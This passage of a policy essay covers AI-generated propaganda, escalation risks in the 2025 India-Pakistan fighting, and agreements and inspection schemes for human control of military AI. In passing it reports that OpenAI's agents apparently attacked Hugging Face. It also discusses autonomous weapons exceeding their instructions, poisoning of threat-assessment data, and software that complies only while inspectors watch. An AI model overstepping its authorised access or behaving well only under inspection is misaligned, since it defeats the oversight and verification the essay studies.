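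A company that sells propaganda has a strong incentive to exaggerate what its software can do, so the documents are weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. The profiles of lawmakers are better evidence of the company's aims. They suggest it is interested in reaching a few thousand influential people, which depends more on persuasion than on a mass audience.

### A contest between chatbots and champions

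The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a neutral chat about something else.

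The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best could win £1,000. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics and were paid to research them.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
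| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

Speed seems to explain most of the advantage. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

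In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect on opinions, or any effect of AI or human persuaders on donations.

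### From a paid conversation to a crowded feed

These participants had agreed to a conversation, were being paid, and typically stayed for 14 minutes. Someone scrolling through a feed may give a post two seconds, and the next post may contradict it. Suppose 100,000 people see an account's posts and 1 percent of them have a full conversation with it. Even if those 1,000 people move by 12.9 points each, the average change across the whole audience is only

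0.01 × 12.9 ≈ 0.13 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that for mass persuasion, the number of people reached can matter more than how persuasive each message is. They add that their human persuaders were strangers to the audience, and that AI may have less of an advantage over someone the audience already trusts. A president's old friend, for example, might be hard to displace. The topics were also domestic policies, so the results don't show how easily a chatbot could persuade someone to support a war.

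The rapid fading is less reassuring in a crisis than in an election campaign, because a crisis may last only a few days. The average effect also matters less if the operator is targeting particular people, since moving one adviser by 13 points might achieve something even though moving 100,000 voters by 0.13 points probably would not.

### Four routes to escalation

**False news can reach leaders.** In December 2016 a false news story, which named the wrong Israeli defence minister, claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the threat was fictitious, and nothing further happened, but the two countries were not in a crisis at the time.

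Leaders also have intelligence agencies to check reports. A forgery is most dangerous when it concerns something the agencies cannot check quickly, such as what an enemy leader has just decided. Hackenburg's experiments cannot measure this risk, because the participants were members of the public without intelligence staff. A wargame could measure it if the organisers gave half the teams a forged recording and compared their orders with the other teams' orders.

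**The public makes compromise harder.** A leader may know that a video of murdered prisoners is fake and still face voters who believe it. In the survey experiments on cyberattacks, people were much more willing to retaliate when an attack had killed someone, so invented deaths might have a similar effect for as long as people believed in them. But those surveys measured opinion, and a leader can ignore opinion for a few days, especially if he controls the television news.

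**False data can mislead a rival's AI.** Rebecca Hersman, who proposed the idea of wormhole escalation, warns in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* that an enemy could contaminate the data that AI systems use to assess threats, which could push leaders into a quick decision based on bad intelligence. Ordinary propaganda could contaminate the data if the systems read news and social media.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a rival is moving its nuclear warheads, and the software finds ten reports that it is. Each report is twice as likely to appear if the story is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, each one doubles the odds, which go from 1:99 to

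2¹⁰ : 99 = 1,024 : 99,

or a probability of about 91 percent. If one person wrote all ten, they are worth no more than a single report, and the probability is only about 2 percent.

Propagandists already create this kind of false confirmation. Anthropic describes a former editor at Sputnik Moldova whose Claude-written stories appeared in several Russian and Moldovan outlets, as if each had confirmed them independently. It also found a network of about 70 fake news sites that published nearly identical articles on the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes, changing the tone for different regions. Software that searches for copied sentences can miss this kind of coordination, because a language model can easily write ten versions of a story with no sentences in common.

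Experiments on automation bias suggest that staff might not catch the mistake. But those experiments did not test errors that an enemy had chosen to look plausible. In a better test, one team would plant false reports and another would decide how to act on the software's assessment.

**The target retaliates for the interference.** After Russia interfered in the 2016 American election, the United States expelled 35 Russian diplomats. On the day of the 2018 midterm elections, US Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access at a Russian troll farm. Neither response led to fighting. In one of the earlier surveys, which covered cyberattacks rather than propaganda, Americans were less willing to retaliate when they were unsure who was responsible.

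AI makes it easier to blame the wrong actor for a covert influence operation. Anthropic found one man in rural Bangladesh who used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 false headlines in support of the Awami League, the party that had lost power in 2024. Some of his stories also suited India's interests, but Anthropic found no sign that any government was behind them. To an outsider, his output could have looked like the work of an Indian agency, and Bangladesh's government might have treated it that way during a border clash.

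### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India fired missiles at what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan, and the two countries fought for about 100 hours. It was probably the first conflict between nuclear-armed rivals in which both sides used AI-generated misinformation, according to *How AI could make wars go nuclear*.

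For *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, Khan, Raj and Khan (2025) collected 1,200 posts about the fighting. One of the most widely seen fakes was an AI-generated image of Rawalpindi's cricket stadium in ruins, which got 9.6 million views on X. Of the 437 X posts they examined, only 73 carried a Community Note, a correction added by users.

A deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person, used altered footage from a 2024 press conference to show a Pakistani general admitting the loss of two aircraft. According to Bellingcat's *India-Pakistan Conflict* (2025), several Indian media companies reported it as news, including NDTV, one of the country's largest broadcasters. Another deepfake, in which Donald Trump promised to "destroy Pakistan", had little effect because Indian fact-checkers exposed it quickly.

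But old or unrelated material was a more common source of false stories than AI. The Indian fact-checking website BOOM (2025) published 101 fact-checks that month, 69 of them about the conflict. Old or unrelated material accounted for 64.4 percent of the total, while 13 fact-checks involved AI. Indian news outlets used a photograph of a 2023 naval exercise to report that the navy had attacked Karachi's port, and a government minister, Kiren Rijiju, shared the story. Other channels announced a coup in Pakistan and the capture of Islamabad. Pakistani accounts passed off a video from Indonesia as an attack on an Indian army base and claimed that Indian troops had raised a white flag.

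Much of this was done openly. The Jaipur Dialogues, an Indian nationalist account, told its more than 460,000 followers, "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it." Such users may have helped their government without taking orders from it. The case is therefore better evidence about how false stories affect a crisis than about secret government campaigns.

It is also hard to tell who believed the stories. Journalists and at least one minister repeated some of them, but view counts on X may include people who were laughing at the picture.

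Khan and colleagues conclude that disinformation fed the escalation. But their evidence is posts and broadcasts, which cannot show why either government acted as it did. No decision by India or Pakistan is known to have depended on a fake. India had planned its first strikes before the surge of false stories on 7 May, so those stories could at most have worsened the later fighting.

Official information may have reduced the demand for fakes. Jency Jacob, BOOM's managing editor, said in the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* that Indian authorities showed images of the first strikes at press conferences, which "somehow satisfied Indian audiences". He said Indians felt less need at that stage to make up evidence of success.

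By the morning of 10 May the two countries were attacking each other's air bases. According to India, the head of Pakistan's military operations called his Indian counterpart that afternoon, and they agreed to stop firing at five o'clock. Trump announced the ceasefire and claimed credit for it. Pakistan thanked him, while India insists that the two countries negotiated it directly.

Indian viewers had heard that their forces were winning spectacularly, yet their government stopped after four days, which is evidence against the idea that false stories make compromise impossible. False claims of victory may even have made it easier for both governments to stop, as they perhaps did in 2019. But the compromise angered some of the public. Indian nationalists abused Vikram Misri, the foreign secretary, who had announced the ceasefire, and he locked his X account.

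The most worrying story appeared two days later, late on 12 May, when several prominent Indian accounts posted nearly identical claims that radiation was leaking in Pakistan. They supported the claims with a forged government letter and old photographs of Covid patients. The International Atomic Energy Agency later said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked. If Pakistanis had believed the story while Indian missiles were still landing, they might have thought that India had attacked their nuclear weapons.

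### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that most influence operations reach few people and change little, with or without AI. In WPTV's *Evolution, not revolution*, Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, describes AI as "new tools to do the same old job". Research on the 2016 US election also supports the sceptics. Gregory Eady and colleagues compared the survey answers of about 1,500 American Twitter users with the posts those users had seen from Russian accounts. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and seeing the posts was not measurably related to changes in attitudes or voting.

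OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that likes and retweets are the wrong way to judge China's operations, which combine online manipulation with offline coercion. This combination is a good reason to take the operations seriously as repression, but it is weaker evidence that they could start a war, since frightening a dissident abroad rarely changes what the host government does with its armed forces.

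The sceptics are probably right about mass opinion in peacetime, and the Indian case suggests that two governments can make peace even when fakes get millions of views. The sceptics' evidence is less relevant to operations aimed at a few officials, or at software that gathers intelligence. Audience size is a poor measure of how dangerous these operations are. The story that fooled Pakistan's defence minister in 2016 came from an obscure website, and would have scored low on the Breakout Scale until he replied to it.

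## Agreements on human control and crisis communication

In 2016, Israel used Twitter to deny the false story that had fooled Pakistan's defence minister, who had no Israeli ambassador to ask because the two countries have no diplomatic relations. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for urgent questions about AI, and many governments have promised that people will stay in control of the most dangerous military decisions. Almost all of these promises are political statements, which a government can drop without breaking any law. The table shows the main ones as of late November 2026.

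| Instrument | What it contains | Who is missing or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Testing, legal review and oversight by senior officials | China and Russia |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Every other nuclear power |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | A request to keep AI in nuclear command under human control | The United States and Russia voted against |
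| Summit on responsible military AI, February 2026 | Twenty principles | The United States and China |
| Trump-Xi agreement, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Every other country |
| Review conference on conventional weapons, November 2026 | Two more years of drafting rules on autonomous weapons | Nobody, since one objection would have blocked it |

### The decision to use nuclear weapons

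In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted by Lonergan. The agreement does not cover software that reports an attack or ranks a president's options, and it has no way to check compliance.

Britain, France and the United States had made a broader promise in 2022. The American version, which *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* quotes from that year's nuclear posture review, keeps a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. The word "informing" seems to extend the promise to early warning. But a posture review is a statement of policy that a later president can rewrite. Pakistan accepted similar language at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Russia has made no comparable promise, and North Korea's nuclear law provides for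 an automatic strike.

Promises that cover only the final decision to use nuclear weapons still allow AI in the steps before it. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball, quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March that AI was now "integral" to his command's mission. Kimball worries that the speed AI allows will weaken human oversight of nuclear plans as well as decisions.

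In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a nonbinding resolution asking nuclear-armed states to publish policies that keep AI in nuclear command systems under human control. More than a hundred states voted for it. The United States voted against it, although it had already made much the same commitment. It may have accepted the principle but not wanted the Assembly to tell it what to put in its nuclear doctrine.

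The Non-Proliferation Treaty binds its members, but it contains no rule on AI. Its members held their latest review conference in New York in spring 2026. A review conference cannot add a legal duty, because amending the treaty requires separate ratification, including by all five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so even an amendment would not bind four of the nine nuclear-armed states.

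### Declarations on other military uses

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023, and about sixty countries have endorsed it. They agree to test their systems, review whether new weapons are lawful, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. An early draft also called for human control over nuclear use, but the United States removed that sentence before other countries signed up.

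A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has been losing support. About sixty countries, including the United States, endorsed the document from the 2024 summit in Seoul. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed its 20 principles, which included human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and clear chains of command. Britain and France were among the 35, but the United States and China declined. The principles were not legally binding, so the countries that declined were not avoiding a treaty obligation.

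### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty with 128 member states, which add a protocol for each type of weapon they want to restrict. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers before any army had used them. However, a protocol binds only the states that join it, and 111 had joined the one on blinding lasers by May 2026.

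The Convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. The fullest account is in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the conference documents. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a protocol, with a draft ready in 2027. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could update such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

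The members agreed to have a group of government experts write a document, but left open whether it would be binding. The group will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028, when it will also recommend the document's legal form. Although the decision does not include the word "negotiate", it is still a step forward, since the group's previous task was only to collect possible elements of such a document.

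Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome of UN talks on autonomous weapons a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

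The Convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision, but the General Assembly votes by majority. On 29 October its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the Convention's members to start negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

The experts had already agreed on some measures in September. Their report calls for responsible human command, limits on an autonomous weapon's targets, area and period of operation, and a way to stop the weapon where feasible. It also says that states should guard against automation bias and that responsibility for an attack cannot pass to a machine. But the Red Cross points out that the experts could not agree on what to ban. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users cannot predict.

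### From Washington to Shenzhen

On 24 and 25 September 2026 Xi visited Donald Trump in Washington. The American summary announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November. (The Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".) The Chinese summary said that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and that "AI must be kept under human control". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, notes that the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share.

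Trump and Xi discussed AI again when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said on 10 November that the meeting would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session under the dialogue's name, or whether the incident channel is working yet.

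The next day Bessent announced a further understanding. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first version would cover every target on a list, while the second might leave out a patrol boat that opens fire during a standoff, a small action that might start an accidental war.

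VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi spoke only in general terms of keeping AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has said what counts as a major action or how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also promised "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. He met with Xi and Vladimir Putin that week, and they agreed to keep discussing nuclear risks.

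### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

Lonergan treats the September agreement as a set of confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that lower the risk of countries misreading each other without limiting their forces. She argues against judging it as arms control, because it does not limit what either country can build and has no means of enforcement. On her view, it succeeds if the two governments understand each other better in a crisis. She draws guidance from the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow tried several such measures.

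During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a letter from Khrushchev took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a hotline. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, which gave each side time to translate the messages and think about them. Operators tested it every hour. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American spy ship *Liberty*. The US Navy sent aircraft towards the ship, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were in the air.

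That message was useful because Johnson knew what his aircraft were doing and Soviet forces could watch them. With software, a government may not know what has happened, just as OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

In 1971 the superpowers also promised to tell each other about nuclear accidents and some planned missile launches. Lawfare suggests a similar agreement for AI, in which the United States and China would notify each other of large training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. Each side would learn that a system exists, which can prevent some surprises, but would not learn how it will behave.

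The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 addressed harassment and collisions between American and Soviet ships. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* had collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. Under the agreement, crews may not point guns at passing ships or shine searchlights at their bridges, and they use agreed signals to announce manoeuvres. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review incidents. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet, so neither navy had to give up anything it valued.

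The Incidents at Sea Agreement worked largely because both crews could see a violation and photograph it. Their officers also had a personal interest in avoiding collisions and understood each other's work. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" on the same model, as a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning.

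Part of the old agreement would carry over easily to uncrewed boats. They can keep their distance and signal their turns, and a rival can see whether they do. But officers can learn from an incident only if they know its cause. A captain could explain at the annual meeting why he had turned, and his navy could discipline him. If software made the turn, engineers may struggle to explain why, and an update may have replaced the software by the time of the meeting.

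### Who would answer the call

The United States and China have a hotline between their capitals and a telephone link between their defence ministries. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that these channels fall short in speed, resilience, agreed procedures and technical expertise. For example, a general who answers the phone may not understand the implications of an AI model being stolen.

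A larger problem is that nobody may answer. When the United States tried to call about a Chinese balloon over US territory in February 2023, Chinese officials did not take the calls. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. A faster line won't help unless Beijing lets junior officials pass on facts before the leaders have decided what to say.

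Regular contact between the United States and China may help. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that the two countries can sustain talks when they meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and both see some practical value. Their model is a 1998 agreement under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. The model is imperfect because China suspended those talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the U.S. House of Representatives visited Taiwan, when the risk of an incident had risen.

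Both governments would also need to hear about incidents themselves. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into a website in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research centre, expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A lower threshold would give earlier warning, but officials could start to ignore the reports if they often received ones about minor break-ins.

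A guilty government could use the channel to lie. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an intrusion was an accident. An innocent government would always call to say so, and a guilty one would make the same call 80 percent of the time. After the call, the probability of an accident is

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 56 percent.

The call has barely helped. Now suppose the caller also sends evidence, such as the agent's records, that an innocent government could always provide but a guilty one could fake only 10 percent of the time. The probability rises to

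0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91 percent.

So the two countries should agree in advance on what evidence comes with a message, and make sure that companies keep it.

### Two proposals from one dialogue

Brookings and Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit, two participants published proposals together in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. The proposals overlap but are not a joint plan.

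Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only people to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the victim could not easily tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. Her rule would still allow such attacks if a person ordered them.

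Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for AI incidents. A government could use the hotline to report that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, which would suit a government that does not yet know what its software has done.

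Jiang also wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. This is probably the most useful item on either list, because the statements from 2024 and 2026 all depend on a phrase that nobody has defined.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, and not all Chinese experts want to start with military uses. An article from CISS, a centre at Tsinghua, recommends starting with misuse by non-state actors, such as AI-enabled cybercrime and biological weapons, as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Success there could build working relationships, but it would leave control over weapons for later.

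### What an inspector could check

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Conventional weapons are an easier place to start. For example, the United States and China could agree that an uncrewed patrol boat may fire only after an officer approves, and that each side may inspect the other's boats.

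The inspectors could begin by examining how people supervise the boats. They could look at the officer's console, ask how many boats each officer oversees, and check whether anyone is on duty at night.

Next they would want to know whether a boat can fire without approval. They could run drills in which the officer refuses, and see whether the boat holds its fire. If a faulty boat would ignore a refusal 1 percent of the time, the chance that 100 drills reveal nothing is

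0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent.

With 300 drills, it falls to about 5 percent. Drills can therefore find accidental faults, but they are much less useful against cheating. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A navy could similarly program its boats to comply only when inspectors are present.

The inspectors would also need to know that the software stays the same after they leave. They could record its hash, a short string computed from the whole program. Altering even one character of the program changes the hash, so they could check for changes later without reading the program. But they would have to trust the computer that reports the hash, and a navy that updates its software every week would need a new inspection after each update.

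After a real attack, inspectors would want to know whether an officer had approved it. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that weapons keep a sealed record of every attack. The state would publish only the record's hash at the time, and open the record later if someone questioned the attack. A matching hash would prove that nobody had changed the record since, but not that the record was accurate to begin with. The answer would also probably come too late to calm a crisis.

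Even a perfect record of approvals would not show that the officer had made a real decision. To check that, the two states would have to replace the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" with rules about what an officer needs in order to decide.

| What the officer needs | A rule that two states could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The power to refuse | A physical switch in the firing circuit | There may be a hidden way around it |
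| Time | A minimum number of minutes for each target | The officer can wait without looking |
| Information | A list of what the screen must show | It may reveal what the sensors can see |
| Independent judgment | Officers reject most of the false targets that testers plant | A state can train a few officers for the test |
| A limited approval | Each approval covers a set area and expires after a set time | The limits are software settings |

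Time is the easiest of these to measure. On the first day of the 2026 war, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran. One person reviewing them over 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each, and ten people sharing the work would have had about 14 minutes. These figures are illustrations and don't describe how US forces actually reviewed their targets. At a given pace of strikes, a minimum review time per target would require a minimum number of reviewers, which an inspector could check by counting staff.

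Almost none of this would work for nuclear command. No government will let a rival's inspectors into the rooms where it would order a nuclear strike, or let them record which software it uses there, so the promise Biden and Xi made depends on each government's own fear of losing control.

### Whether such rules are empty or costly

Critics can object that these promises are empty because governments only promise what they already intended to do. Bessent came close to admitting this when he said the Shenzhen understanding had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. A rule probably does not change much if a country gives up nothing by following it.

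Such a rule can still matter inside a government. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. An officer who wants to slow things down can point to a promise the president has made, but only if the promise is specific. A general promise of "human control" doesn't rule out a plan in which a person approves a thousand targets in a day.

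The opposite objection is that a rule that imposes real limits hurts the side that keeps it. At the summit in A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country would like limits but fears being the only one to observe them. This kind of fear has weakened the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which more than 160 countries joined but Russia did not. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided that keeping the ban had become too dangerous, and left the treaty.

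How much a rule hampers a military in combat depends on what the rule covers. Requiring an officer's approval before a ship fires on another crewed vessel hampers a navy much less than requiring approval to shoot down each incoming missile. The Incidents at Sea Agreement lasted partly because it covered only peacetime behaviour and left the US and Soviet navies free to fight.

The 163 countries that voted for negotiations in October could write their own treaty on autonomous weapons outside the Convention, as supporters of the mine ban did in the 1990s. It could include the prohibitions the Red Cross wants, and it might discourage arms companies in the countries that joined. But the United States, Russia and China would probably stay out. A modest agreement that included both the United States and China would do more to prevent a war between them than a strict treaty they didn't join.
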